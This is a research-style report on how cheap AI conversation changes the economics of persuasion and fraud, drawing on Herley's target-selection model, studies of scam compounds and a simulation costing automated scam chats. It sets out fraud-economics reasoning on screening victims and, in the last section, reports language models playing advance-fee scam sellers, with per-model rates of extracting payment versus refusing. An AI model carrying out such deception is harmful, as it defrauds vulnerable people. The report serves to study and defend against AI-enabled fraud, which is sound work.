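# Cheap AI persuasion at volume and the selection of vulnerable targets

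## What is being compared and how to count the harm

AI persuasion is the use of chatbots and similar systems to change what people believe or do. Anyone who wants to sell, campaign, recruit or defraud can use such a system on strangers. In this report, the operator is whoever does so.

Suppose two operators have the same budget. One uses a weak persuader to hold a million conversations with whoever will answer. The other uses a strong persuader to hold a thousand conversations, each costing a thousand times as much. A weak persuader is a cheap bot that changes the behaviour of very few of the people it contacts. A strong persuader is a system that succeeds more often per person contacted because it has better training, knows something about the person, or keeps at it for longer.

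The conversion rate is the share of people contacted who do what the operator wants. If every success does the same harm, the thousand excellent conversations need a conversion rate a thousand times higher to do as much harm as the million weak ones. A weak persuader that converts 1 person in 10,000 converts 100 of its million, so the strong one has to convert 100 of its thousand. If the weak one converts more than 1 in 1,000, the strong one cannot match it, because it would have to convert more people than it talks to.

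### Skill and choice of target

That arithmetic treats the two groups of people as alike, and they usually aren't. An operator who pays for excellent conversations will probably also choose targets carefully. Skill per conversation and choice of target are separate properties, but people often attribute the effects of one to the other.

A viable target is a person who would yield what the operator wants if pursued to the end. The term comes from *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012), which models how a fraudster decides whom to pursue. A wealthy person is viable only if the operator can extract their money. The density, *d*, is the share of viable targets in the population contacted.

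An invented example shows how the two properties differ. The weak persuader wins over 10% of the viable people it talks to, and the strong one wins over 50%. Each holds 1,000 conversations, either with random strangers or with people from a well-chosen list.

| Expected victims per 1,000 conversations | Random strangers (1 in 10,000 viable) | Chosen list (1 in 10 viable) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak persuader | 0.01 | 10 |
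| Strong persuader | 0.05 | 50 |

Skill multiplies the number of victims per conversation by five, and the list multiplies it by a thousand. The clumsy operator's million conversations with random strangers would produce 10 victims. The excellent operator would produce an average of 0.05 victims from random strangers and 50 from the list. Using the list therefore makes the excellent operator the worse of the two.

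Selecting a target and persuading them are hard to tell apart in practice, because an operator can use the same personal information for both. Experiments can separate them by assigning people at random. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions and give money to the organisations behind them. Eight persuasion strategies raised petition signing by between 16.2 and 23.7 percentage points, a fairly narrow range. An exploratory analysis found that the effects on behaviour were concentrated among people who already supported the cause, so who was being persuaded mattered a good deal. These were paid participants doing something with little at stake, so the finding may not carry over to a fraud that empties a bank account.

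### The harm identity

The whole comparison can be put in one line:

**expected harm = people contacted × share viable × success rate among the viable × harm per success**

If an operator contacts 100 million people and 1 in 10,000 is a viable target, there are 10,000 viable targets. If the operator persuades half of them and each loses $2,000, the 5,000 victims lose $10 million in total.

The success rate falls short of 100% because operators do not pursue every viable person to the end. Messages go unread, conversations break off, or a relative steps in. A stronger system raises this rate. It may also persuade people whom a weaker system could never have persuaded, and that gain belongs in *d*, so a density is meaningful only for a given appeal and kind of persuader. The four factors are also not independent, since an operator who contacts more people may use up the best prospects and alert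 the platforms. The identity also leaves out the time and trust lost by the other 99,995,000 people. Herley suggests that these losses can be many times the takings in broadcast attacks such as spam.

Averaged over everyone contacted, the same campaign cost ten cents per person and changed the behaviour of 0.005% of them, or 1 in 20,000. Any study that measured the mean effect would correctly report that it was close to zero.

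A trial would probably miss the victims. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports an experiment with just over 10,000 participants, which is large for this field. If all of them had talked to a bot that converts 1 person in 20,000, the expected number of victims would have been 0.5, and the chance of seeing none about 60%. A 95% chance of seeing at least one would require about 60,000 participants. Finding no victims among 10,000 people would still be statistically compatible with a true rate as high as 3 in 10,000, which would mean 30,000 victims in 100 million contacts.

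Wide reach can also outweigh low persuasiveness when no rare, highly susceptible people are involved. Jennifer Allen and her co-authors studied 13,206 vaccine-related links that circulated widely on Facebook in the first three months of the COVID-19 vaccine rollout. According to MIT Sloan, they combined each link's predicted persuasiveness with the number of users who saw it. Stories that fact-checkers had flagged as false were more persuasive per view, but unflagged vaccine-skeptical stories lowered vaccination intentions 46 times as much in total because many more people saw them. One Chicago Tribune article reached over 50 million users, more than six times the views of all the flagged content combined, according to the infectious-disease news service CIDRAP. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Biased news can be more dangerous than fake news on social media*, Allen roughly estimates that about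 3 million people might otherwise have been vaccinated. These are estimates of intentions, extrapolated from a survey, and the content was ordinary journalism. They support the claim that the first factor in the identity can dominate, but they provide little evidence about whether there are rare susceptible people whom high-volume persuasion could reach, since the harm here came from a small effect on a very large number of people.

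### Finding the few among the many

The operator in the worked example does not know who the 10,000 viable people are, but may know the density, which is the base rate of viability. A base rate is how common a trait or outcome is in a population before anyone knows anything about a particular individual.

For the operator, a true positive is someone who yields something when pursued, and a false positive is someone who is pursued but yields nothing. A bank's fraud team uses the same terms for its own alerts, though its interests are opposed to the operator's. Screening is any step in which the operator drops people who look unlikely to yield anything.

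When viable targets are rare, even a fairly good screen keeps mostly people who aren't viable. Suppose 10,000 people out of 100 million are viable, and a screen keeps 90% of them and 10% of everyone else. It keeps 9,000 viable people and about 10 million others. The proportion of viable people is nine times higher than before, but still below 1 in 1,000. A human scammer who has to type to each person would spend too much time on the others to make a profit. A bot might still make one, and this is the main reason to think that cheap conversation changes anything.

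Targets can also screen themselves by answering a message or ignoring it, which is called self-selection. A mass email costs almost nothing per recipient, and the people who reply separate themselves from those who delete it. Herley argues that the absurdity of the classic Nigerian email helps the scammer because it puts off people who would have backed out later.

Self-selection can also make the statistics misleading. If 1 person in 1,000 replies to a message and 1 in 20 of those who reply pays, the success rate per reply is 5%, which sounds very persuasive. The rate per person contacted is 1 in 20,000, the same as in the worked example. Experiments have the opposite problem because they pay people to talk to the bot, including people who would never have replied to it.

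### Where people disagree

Some researchers think the danger is overstated because people are hard to persuade. Others answer that sending messages at high volume reaches the rare susceptible person, so the typical person's resistance is irrelevant. A third view is that the same persuaders increasingly have both skill and volume, which would make the contrast between weak and strong persuaders outdated.

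The sceptics have good recent evidence. Simon writes in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* that the scenario in which AI persuasion skews elections "isn't even close". Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something similar in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 people four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's version covertly argued against each user's position on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. This moved views by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation. Much of the gap arose because the bot raised the topic in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it. But people who did encounter it also moved little, by an estimated 0.068 standard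 deviations.

It is less clear how far this applies beyond politics. An average shift of 0.034 standard deviations could mean that everyone moved slightly, or that 1 person in 30 moved by a full standard deviation and nobody else moved. Subgroup comparisons like those Velez and colleagues ran can detect some differences between large groups, but not an effect confined to 1 person in 10,000. Their bot also had to wait for an opening in an ordinary chat, whereas a fraudster's bot raises the subject itself and risks being ignored. The strongest support for the sceptical view would be near-zero effects on costly behaviour in samples large enough to include rare victims.

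Testing the volume view requires complete campaign records of messages sent, replies received and payments made. The evidence supports the view if the number of victims keeps growing as more people are contacted, even though the typical recipient does nothing, but not if replies rise and payments don't. Herley guessed that the density of viable targets for the Nigerian scam was perhaps 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, or even lower.

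Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, warned that AI could make personalised persuasion available at scale, and *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* likewise describes influence campaigns gaining reach and precision together. A newer study by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how AI systems compare with tournament winners, professional canvassers and elite competitive debaters. The AI beat every group, and it shifted opinions 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters did. It wrote replies of 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When limited to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The AI's persuasive advantage therefore came largely from producing a lot of text quickly, which also makes it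 cheap to run in volume.

This does not mean that an operator can get both for free. Those conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the participants were paid to take part. The same paper cautions that exposure may matter more than persuasiveness in mass persuasion. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) includes the cost of exposure and estimates $48–$74 per persuaded voter, against $100 for traditional campaigning. That saving is modest for a technology that makes the conversation itself almost free, which suggests that much of the remaining cost lies in getting people to listen. The merging view would be right if the best systems cost about as much per conversation as the worst and kept their advantage among people who are not paid to stay.

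### Which harm

"Harm per success" means different things for lost money, changed attitudes and violence, and evidence about one is a poor guide to the others. In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared 15 combinations of model and conversation type and found no correlation between their effects on attitudes and their effects on behaviour (r = 0.05). Packing a conversation with information had the largest effect on attitudes but, in the second experiment, the smallest effect on petition signing. Burtell and Woodside borrow an older distinction between an opinion (the answer a person usually gives to a question) and an attitude (an inclination to approach or avoid something). They expect the worst effects to come from changed attitudes, since these are more closely tied to action. Most of what experimenters call attitude change is a change in a rating on a scale, so by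 that distinction it is a change of opinion and weak evidence about what anyone will do.

Financial loss is the easiest harm to count. A few people lose a lot of money, and the millions who ignored the message don't offset their losses, so an average effect is nearly useless as a measure of danger. The average is much more useful for political attitudes, because small shifts add up in an election. Velez and colleagues estimate their stealth effect at about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no version of the policy question, with a margin of error that includes zero. They note that effects this small could still matter in a close race.

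With violence, one success may be the entire harm, and the estimate depends on a density of susceptible people so low that nobody has measured it. At 100 million contacts and a 50% success rate, a density of 1 in 10 million gives five attackers, while a density of 1 in a billion gives a 1-in-20 chance of one attacker. An experiment on a few thousand people could not distinguish between those densities.

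## Deciding which targets are worth pursuing

The number of viable targets in a population limits the harm an operator can do. How close the operator comes to that limit depends on finding those targets, and every wrong guess wastes resources. Herley, a security researcher at Microsoft, built his 2012 model around these losses.

### What a wrong guess costs

Take a population of *N* people, of whom a share *d* are viable. Pursuing a viable person brings the operator a net gain *G*, meaning the takings minus the cost of getting them. Pursuing anyone else brings in nothing and costs *C*. The operator pursues a fraction *t* of the viable people (the true positive rate) and a fraction *f* of everyone else (the false positive rate). Herley writes *tp* and *fp* for these, and the other symbols are his. The operator ends up with *d·t·N* true positives worth *G* each and (1 − *d*)·*f·N* false positives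 costing *C* each:

**return = N × [d·t·G − (1 − d)·f·C]**

Herley assumes that a viable person always pays in the end, so the success rate in the harm identity is 100%. A woman who believes the story for three weeks, then asks her bank about it and never pays, therefore counts as a false positive, though she took up a lot of the scammer's effort.

The return is positive when *d·t·G* is larger than (1 − *d*)·*f·C*. Dividing both sides by *f·d·G* gives the profit condition:

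**t / f > (1 − d)·C / (d·G)**

The left side is how many times more likely the operator is to pursue a viable person than a non-viable one. The right side is the odds against viability, multiplied by the cost of a mistake divided by the gain.

An operator who pursues everyone has *t* = *f* = 1, and the condition simplifies to *d* > *C*/(*G* + *C*). If 1% of people are viable, pursuing everyone is profitable only when the gain is more than 99 times the cost of a mistake. If mistakes cost nothing, it is profitable whenever anyone is viable. Herley gives spam as an example where mistakes cost almost nothing.

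In an invented example, an operator can reach 10 million people, of whom 1 in 10,000, or 1,000 people, are viable targets worth $2,000 each. A human has to do the talking, and each dead end costs $20 in labour. Pursuing everyone brings in $2 million but wastes about $200 million on the other 9,999,000 people, for a loss of about $198 million.

At these prices, the operator makes money only if *t*/*f* is above 100. Suppose a screen passes 50% of the viable people (*t*) and 0.1% of the others (*f*), a ratio of 500. The operator then gets 500 victims worth $1 million in total and spends $200,000 on 9,999 people who aren't viable, for a profit of about $800,000. The other 500 viable people escape because the screen rejects them.

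A ratio of 100 is hard to reach. Herley's *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* cites figures for mammograms, which flag 94% of cancers and 6.5% of healthy patients, a ratio of 14.5. For appendicitis surgery the ratio is 7.8. Doctors reached those ratios with decades of work and millions of confirmed cases. They could raise the ratio by flagging only the clearest cases, but they would then miss more sick patients, and the operator faces the same trade-off.

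### The ROC curve and where to stop

In Herley's model, the operator scores each person using visible information and pursues everyone above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off brings in more viable targets but also more non-viable ones.

Plotting *t* against *f* for every possible cut-off produces a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve runs from the bottom left, where the cut-off is so high that the operator pursues nobody, to the top right, where it is so low that the operator pursues everybody. It climbs steeply at first, because the best prospects are concentrated among the highest scorers, and flattens as the operator works down the list. Scores no better than chance would give a straight diagonal line. The area under the curve measures how good the screen is, and equals the chance that a random viable person outscores a random non-viable one. In Herley's main example,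 the area is 0.9.

Where should the operator stop? Each step down the list adds some viable people and some others, and the step is worth taking as long as the viable people bring in more than the others cost. Setting the derivative of the return with respect to *f* to zero gives the stopping point:

**slope of the ROC curve = (1 − d)·C / (d·G)**

The stopping rule has the same right-hand side as the profit condition. The profit condition compares it with the ratio *t*/*f* across everyone the operator pursues, while the stopping rule compares it with the ratio among the last few people the operator adds.

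An operator who stops at this point deliberately leaves some viable people alone, because they look so much like everyone else that pursuing them would cost more than it would bring in. If 1 person in 10 is viable and the gain is nine times the cost of a mistake, the required slope is 1, and with the 0.9 screen the operator pursues 81.8% of the viable people and 18.2% of the others. Herley also shows that the slope at the stopping point is greater than 1 whenever pursuing everyone loses money, so in that case an operator with this screen would pursue at most 81.8% of the viable people.

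The required slope in the $20 example is 100, and the example's assumption about the screen was optimistic. If scores follow bell curves, as Herley assumes, a screen needs an area under the ROC curve of about 0.985 to pass half the viable people and only 1 in 1,000 of the others. With the 0.9 screen, the operator does best by pursuing about 5% of the viable people, which yields 52 victims and a profit of about $46,000.

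### Why victims disappear faster than density

If the density of viable targets falls and everything else stays fixed, there are fewer viable people to find. The required slope also rises, so the operator has to move towards the bottom left of the curve and pursue a smaller share of them. The number of viable people pursued therefore falls faster than density does. The table applies Herley's figures for a 0.95 screen, with a gain of 20 times the cost of a mistake, to a population of 10 million.

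| Density | Viable people | Share of them worth pursuing | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 68.3% | 68,300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 30.1% | 3,010 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 6.5% | 65 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 0.61% | 0.6 |

The first tenfold fall in density cuts the number of victims 23-fold, the next 46-fold and the last more than 100-fold.

Herley's best-known figure is that a tenfold fall in the density of viable targets can cut victims a thousandfold. It assumes the 0.9 screen, a gain of 100 times the cost, and a fall in density from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million. The arithmetic is right, but the figure is easy to over-read because the operator had almost no victims even before the fall. At the higher density, a population of 200 million includes 2,000 viable targets, and the operator can profitably find about four of them. (The paper gives 80 at one point, which fits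 the 0.95 screen better.) At the lower density, the expected number of victims is a few thousandths of one.

This also depends on the scores following bell curves, which make very high scores very rare. An operator who could identify even a small group of viable people with near certainty would keep pursuing them, however rare viable people became in the rest of the population.

Splitting the viable people among different scams has a similar effect. Herley starts with a case in which the operator pursues 34% of the viable people, then divides all the viable people into 20 equal groups, each of which would fall for a different scam. The density for each scam falls to a twentieth of what it was, and an operator who treats the scams as 20 separate opportunities pursues only 2% of the viable people. The number of victims falls 17-fold, even though no one is harder to fool.

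An operator with a small budget has to be more cautious still. Suppose the most profitable strategy finds one victim per thousand attempts, at $20 an attempt. Someone who starts with $10,000 can afford 500 attempts and has about a 60% chance of running out of money before finding a victim. Such an operator also can't tell whether the strategy was bad or just unlucky. Herley gives the example of a scammer who overestimates the density of viable targets tenfold and the gain per victim fivefold, and who mistakes a 0.9 screen for a 0.99 screen. The scammer ends up with about a seven-thousandth of what they expected.

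The operator also has to build the screen, and Herley guesses that a 0.99 screen might take hundreds of known viable people as examples. He calls this a Catch-22, because when viable people are rare, the operator needs an accurate screen to find them at a profit, but has to find many of them before building one. With 1 person in 100,000 viable and $20 lost on each dead end, collecting 100 examples by pursuing people at random would cost about $200 million. Herley concludes that at low enough densities many attacks pose no economic threat, even if plenty of people would fall for them.

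That conclusion depends on his assumption that operators learn only from their own attempts. Robinson and Edwards (2024) note in *Fraudsters target the elderly* that scammers sell one another lists of past victims. A newcomer who buys one gets examples without having to search for them.

### Why an absurd opening message can pay

In the Nigerian scam, the labour starts when somebody replies to the first email. Scammers talk to nearly everyone who replies, so they screen targets through the wording of that email.

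In the online collection of scam emails that Herley examined, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named some other West African country. Herley doubted that this was stupidity, since a scammer who can invent a story about stolen millions can also invent an address in Switzerland. The familiar story puts off anyone who has seen it before, looks it up or shows it to a sensible relative, which saves the scammer days of work on people who are unlikely to pay. A more believable email would bring more replies, including more from people who would pay, but it would earn less because the scammer would also spend more time on people who wouldn't.

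Suppose the screen in the earlier example, which passed 50% of the viable people and 0.1% of the others, was an absurd email, and that a believable one would draw replies from 90% of the viable people and 5% of the others. The believable email would gain 400 more victims, worth $800,000, but it would also draw replies from about 490,000 more people who will never pay, at a cost of $20 each, or $9.8 million. It would lose $8.2 million overall, whereas the absurd email would make a profit of $800,000.

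Marginal Revolution's *Spam and the separating equilibrium* (2012) applied the economic term "separating equilibrium" to Herley's argument. The term describes an arrangement in which different kinds of people reveal themselves by acting differently.

### What changes when a dead end costs five cents

Suppose a bot replaces the human and a dead end now costs $0.05. Nothing else changes, so the bot is no more persuasive than the person was, and the same 1,000 people are viable.

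| Whom the operator pursues | Victims | Dead ends | Return at $20 | Return at $0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | −$198 million | +$1.5 million |
| People who answer a believable message | 900 | 499,950 | −$8.2 million | +$1.8 million |
| People who answer an absurd message | 500 | 9,999 | +$0.8 million | +$1.0 million |

Pursuing everyone used to be ruinous, but it now earns about $1.5 million. At the new price, the 500 viable people whom the absurd message used to screen out are worth pursuing. They had been protected only because scammers couldn't easily tell them apart from people who would waste their time.

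The required ratio *t*/*f* has dropped from 100 to 0.25, and choosing targets at random already gives a ratio of 1, so the operator no longer needs a screen to make a profit. A light screen still helps because even five-cent mistakes add up over 10 million people, which is why the believable message earns slightly more than pursuing everyone. The unwelcome prediction for defenders is that fraudsters have less reason to send messages that look like fraud when conversation is cheap.

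The share of people who are viable targets still matters, but the threshold has fallen. If pursuing someone who isn't viable costs $20, pursuing everyone pays when at least 1 person in 101 is viable. If it costs five cents, about 1 in 40,000 is enough.

The budget trap and the Catch-22 also become less severe. The operator with $10,000 can now pay for 200,000 failed attempts instead of 500. If 1 person in 10,000 is viable, pursuing people at random would turn up about 20 victims, with a negligible chance of finding none. The search would also make money while producing examples for a better screen. At 1 in 100,000, the search would lose about $300,000 by the time it had found 100 victims, which a well-funded group might accept as the cost of learning whom to target. At 1 in a million, the loss is nearly $5 million, and Herley's pessimism about the operator's prospects applies again.

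Schneier and Raghavan (2023), in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, argued that scams had been limited by the labour of talking people into sending money, not by the number of replies. Large language models, the systems behind modern chatbots, had recently become widely available, and they wrote that a model could supply that labour in hundreds or thousands of conversations at once. Students everywhere were testing whether ChatGPT could write phishing emails that got more clicks, and Schneier and Raghavan thought they were testing the wrong thing.

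They also claimed that a subtle and flexible chatbot would fool many people who would never believe the king of Nigeria. In Herley's terms, *C* falls and *d* rises. His example of the 20 stories suggests why the rise in *d* could matter. A human scammer usually sticks to one script, so people who would fall for a different one are safe. If a bot can change its story for each person, the 20 small groups become one large group again.

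In 2023 this was a forecast with no measurements to support it, but the price of the conversation is now known. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) had language models play both seller and buyer in a delivery-fee scam, at a cost of about 2.5 cents per simulated payment. She instructed the buyers to want the item, so the experiment doesn't estimate *d*.

Conversation is also only part of *C*, so making it cheap removes the need to screen only if the rest of the pursuit is cheap too. The operator eventually has to tell the target where to send the money, and the target may be a decoy. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) models fraud in which both the scammers and the decoys are AI agents. The scammers in the model still screen, because a decoy who gets as far as the payment details can report the mule account, a bank account that the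 scammers use to pass stolen money along. If 1 in 1,000 of the people pursued is a decoy and each decoy costs the operator $200 in lost accounts, the average cost of a false positive rises from 5 cents to 25 cents, and pursuing everyone in the example loses about $500,000.

Difficulty cashing out can also limit how many victims a criminal can profit from. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley argues that thieves steal far more bank passwords than they can use, because a money mule can be used for only one or two transfers before the banks start reversing them. A bot that found twice as many victims would be of little use to an operator already short of mules. This is probably less of a problem for scams in which victims send the money themselves, particularly as cryptocurrency.

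### Mass attacks against targeted ones

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010), published two years before the Nigeria paper, compares an attacker who automates everything with one who puts effort into each target. The automated attacker's costs barely grow with the number of targets, so Herley calls the attack scalable. The targeted attacker's costs double when the number of targets doubles.

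As in the harm identity, the reward is the number of people reached times the conversion rate, which Herley calls the yield, times the average value of a victim. For the same budget, the targeted attacker does at least as well only if

**(ratio of yields) × (ratio of values) ≥ ratio of people reached**

where the first two ratios put the targeted attacker on top and the last puts the mass attacker on top.

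Mass attacks can reach far more people than targeted ones for the same money. One documented spam campaign sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. If it only broke even, it also cost $2,800. An attacker who spent an hour of minimum-wage work on each target could reach 386 people for that amount, while the spam campaign reached about 900,000 times as many. Herley cites an experiment in which generic phishing emails fooled 16% of recipients and personalised ones fooled 72%. Even with personalisation making the attack 4.5 times as effective, each victim would have to be worth about 200,000 times as much for the targeted attack to earn the same amount.

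This is why Herley thinks the targeted attacker must look for unusually valuable people. That works only if value is concentrated in a few people and the attacker can tell who they are. Wealth fits well, since fewer than 2% of Americans have more than the average. Most people are not worth an hour of a criminal's time, which Herley offers as one reason so many careless users come to no harm.

Florêncio and Herley make a similar point about personal information in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011). Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally let an attacker into their bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the names are worth.

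The Nigerian scam starts as a mass attack and becomes a targeted one with the first reply, because someone then has to carry on the correspondence. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley classifies labour-intensive manipulation and attacks that use knowledge of the target as non-scalable, and he describes cost as the main constraint on attackers. Language models undermine that classification because a bot can write the replies. Schneier and Raghavan add that data brokers already sell the personal details that used to take an hour to look up.

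Herley also lists drawbacks of mass attacks, which apply to an operator who automates the whole scam. An attack that reaches millions is hard to hide, so it alerts defenders and attracts competitors. As more criminals go after the same asset, each earns less. The operator in the example makes $1.5 million only if no one else is targeting the same population.

### Does the self-selection story hold up?

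The arithmetic about cheap conversation depends only on *d*, *G* and *C*, so it holds whether or not scammers mention Nigeria on purpose. Herley's explanation of why real scammers write absurd emails is a separate claim, and it has drawn several objections.

In Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?*, Umbres points out that Herley has no data on success rates. Herley counted how often emails mention Nigeria but never learned which ones made money. Umbres calls the clumsy email the weapon of the weak scammer, and Herley's evidence can't rule out that the Nigerian emails are mostly failures by beginners, while a few scammers with better stories take most of the money.

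He also offers a rival to Herley's explanation, which is that the first successful scammers were Nigerian and their friends and relatives copied what had worked. Some victims travel to check that the business is real, and a Nigerian gang can stage a meeting in a government office far more easily at home than in Romania. He suggests looking at where the senders are. If many people outside Nigeria pretend to be there despite the inconvenience, that would be some support for Herley.

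Imitation and screening can both explain the absurd emails. If absurd emails earn more than plausible ones because they put off doubters, people will copy the scammers who send them, without anyone needing to understand why the emails work. So evidence of copying is only weak evidence against Herley's screening explanation. The missing payment data is a more serious gap, because without it there is no reason to believe that absurd emails earn more.

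The security blog flyingpenguin disputed the idea that the victims are gullible, arguing that many are confident people who believe they can handle the situation, whatever their friends or bank tell them. Research on who falls for fraud is inconsistent. Robinson and Edwards review some studies that attribute susceptibility to low education and others that find educated people more likely to respond, along with conflicting findings on age and sex.

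This is a problem for Herley's wording more than for his model. He calls viable targets gullible, but the model requires only that people who answer an absurd message are likelier to pay than people who would answer a sensible one. They could be overconfident, lonely, or desperate for money. The model does need the message to deter people who see through it, and some evidence suggests that it often doesn't. In *Compliance with mass marketing solicitation*, 75% of participants identified a letter as fraudulent and 43% considered contacting the sender anyway, so at least 18% did both. Interest fell when the letter asked for a fee, so at least some of those who were tempted would have replied and then refused to pay. An absurd message is supposed to keep these people away, because they take up the scammer's effort without paying.

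Other evidence gives him more support. Jakobsson and Yen (2015), in *How Vulnerable Are We To Scams?*, asked 107 people to name the main risk in each of eight emails. They recognised the two traditional Nigerian scams most often, one of them 93% of the time. For scams aimed at people who had posted classified ads or were looking for work, between 42% and 63% gave answers that would have left them exposed. So the old format does repel most readers. But Jakobsson worked for a company that sells protection against scams, and naming a risk in a survey isn't the same as resisting it. *In their own words* reports that 27.9% of the ways people said they had avoided a fraud involved spotting a mistake. Most of the examples were facts that didn't fit, such as a parcel the person had never ordered, and only some were spelling errors.

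Robinson and Edwards came closest to running an experiment on scammers. They built an automatic system that answered real scam emails in the voice of one of four invented people, or with a neutral script, and assigned scammers to these at random. In total, 296 scammers replied. If scammers behave as Herley describes, they should put more work into people who look likely to pay. The character of a trusting elderly woman drew 5.5 replies per conversation, against 4.0 for the neutral script, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.027, one-tailed). The other three characters showed no significant advantage. With four comparisons, one result at that level is suggestive at best. The characters did not differ detectably in how often scammers answered them at all, which fits Herley's assumption that a scammer starts a conversation with almost anyone who writes back.

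None of these studies varies the opening message and counts who pays, which would be needed to settle the question. Researchers can't run that experiment on real victims, but police might be able to reconstruct it from a fraud operation's seized records. A weaker test is whether absurd openings become rarer as conversation gets cheaper, as Herley's model implies. But Jakobsson and Yen were already describing a shift towards believable, targeted scams in 2015, long before chatbots could hold these conversations, so a further decline in absurd openings could be the same trend continuing.

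## Costing automated conversations and the operations that use them

The previous section assumed that a dead-end conversation costs five cents. Whether that is realistic depends on the scam, because a chat about free furniture takes a few messages, while a fake romance takes weeks. It also depends on what the bot replaces, since some criminals already have very cheap labour.

Researchers have described the romance-baiting scam in more detail than any other human-run operation. Scammers build an online relationship with the victim over weeks, then steer them into a fake investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025, mostly about compounds in Southeast Asia. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them trafficking survivors. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers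 and AI specialists.

### How a scam compound divides the work

Gressel and colleagues call the three stages hook, line and sinker. In the hook stage, workers message large numbers of strangers from accounts with false identities. Within the first few exchanges, they try to learn whether each person has money and how readily that person responds. The team then drops people who have little money, seldom reply or keep expressing doubts.

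In the line stage, the worker builds a relationship with the target. For weeks or months, the worker sends daily messages as an invented person, usually someone attractive and well off, who gradually starts talking about investments. Once the target trusts this person, the worker has to hand the conversation over.

Senior staff run the sinker stage. They bring the victim onto a fake trading platform that displays invented profits, often let them withdraw a little real money, and then press for larger deposits until the victim has nothing left or breaks off contact. Losses often reach tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

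The researchers worked out staff roles in one Myanmar division of about 300 people, using floor plans that trafficking victims had sketched and staffing data that HR personnel confirmed. About 260 people, or 87% of the staff, worked on the first two stages. The remaining 40 or so handled closing, management, money laundering and technical work, so fewer than 40 closers dealt with everything the other 260 brought in.

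A compound employs both weak and strong persuaders. The workers who handle the early conversations need little skill, and one survivor described copying and pasting from scripts, though after extensive training. The closers are the organisation's best persuaders, and they talk only to targets who have passed several rounds of screening. The compound therefore uses cheap, high-volume conversations to select targets for skilled persuasion. Automating the early conversations would send more people to the closers without making the closers any less skilled.

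The 87% comes from a single division, and other operations may look quite different. *A World of Deceit* (Amerhauser and Goodwin, 2026) describes scam centres in prisons, apartments, villas and small offices as well as large compounds. A handful of people working from a flat may not have a specialist closer.

### What the workers already used AI for

Gressel and colleagues added questions about AI to their interviews in late 2024, and all 34 insiders they interviewed from then on said their operation used ChatGPT daily. Workers used it to polish their tone, translate, and draft replies from the chat history, then copied the results across by hand. Fewer than 35% described trials that went further, such as one worker using a model to answer several victims at once. Nobody reported a bot that ran the whole line stage, let alone the whole scam.

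The insiders, who gave no figures, said cost was the main obstacle because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying per message for a model.

AI companies reported much the same thing. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that tried to make its existing work more efficient and less error-prone with AI rather than develop new methods based on it. Several months later, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reported that scammers used ChatGPT to write opening messages that were more engaging and less obviously written by a non-native speaker.

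AI can greatly increase one worker's reach even when it replaces nobody. ABC News' *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026), which carries an investigation by the Associated Press and the television programme Frontline, describes how traffickers took Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil to a compound in Myanmar, where he used software built on American AI models. He said he chatted with more than 100 people on a typical shift. Records he smuggled out indicate that he targeted about 50,000 people in at least 17 countries in one month.

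### The price of a short conversation

Squire, who works for the security company F-Secure, simulated a very simple delivery-fee scam. A seller on a marketplace site offers patio furniture for free, asks for a delivery fee in advance, and never delivers. The fee was $70, or $35 in advance and $35 on delivery if the buyer hesitated. Squire gave ten models ordinary instructions to play the seller, without using the word "scam" or trying to get around safeguards.

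Each seller faced four kinds of buyer, 30 times each, for a total of 1,200 conversations. The credulous buyer only needed to know where to send the money. The "progressive" buyer also wanted quick delivery and terms that stayed the same. The cautious buyer disliked paying in advance but could be reassured, such as by splitting the payment. The guarded buyer wanted evidence that the seller was a real person who could be found again.

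The buyer paid in advance in 737 of the 1,200 conversations (61%), usually by the third turn. All 1,200 cost at most $18 in total, or 1.5 cents per conversation and about 2.5 cents per payment. That total covers both sides of the chat, so a real scammer would spend less.

At 1.5 cents a conversation, a $35 fee covers about 2,300 conversations, so the scam would recover the cost of its conversations if only 1 in 2,300 real buyers paid. The five cents assumed in the previous section is therefore a high estimate for a scam this short.

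Results varied widely between models. The last column of the table counts conversations in which the seller refused, warned the buyer, or agreed to take no money until delivery. In the rest, the buyer walked away or nothing was settled.

| Seller | Buyer paid (of 120) | Guarded buyer paid (of 30) | Seller refused, warned or conceded (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 104 | 15 | 3 |
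| GLM-5.3 | 102 | 12 | 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 99 | 19 | 17 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 92 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | 90 | 0 | 29 |
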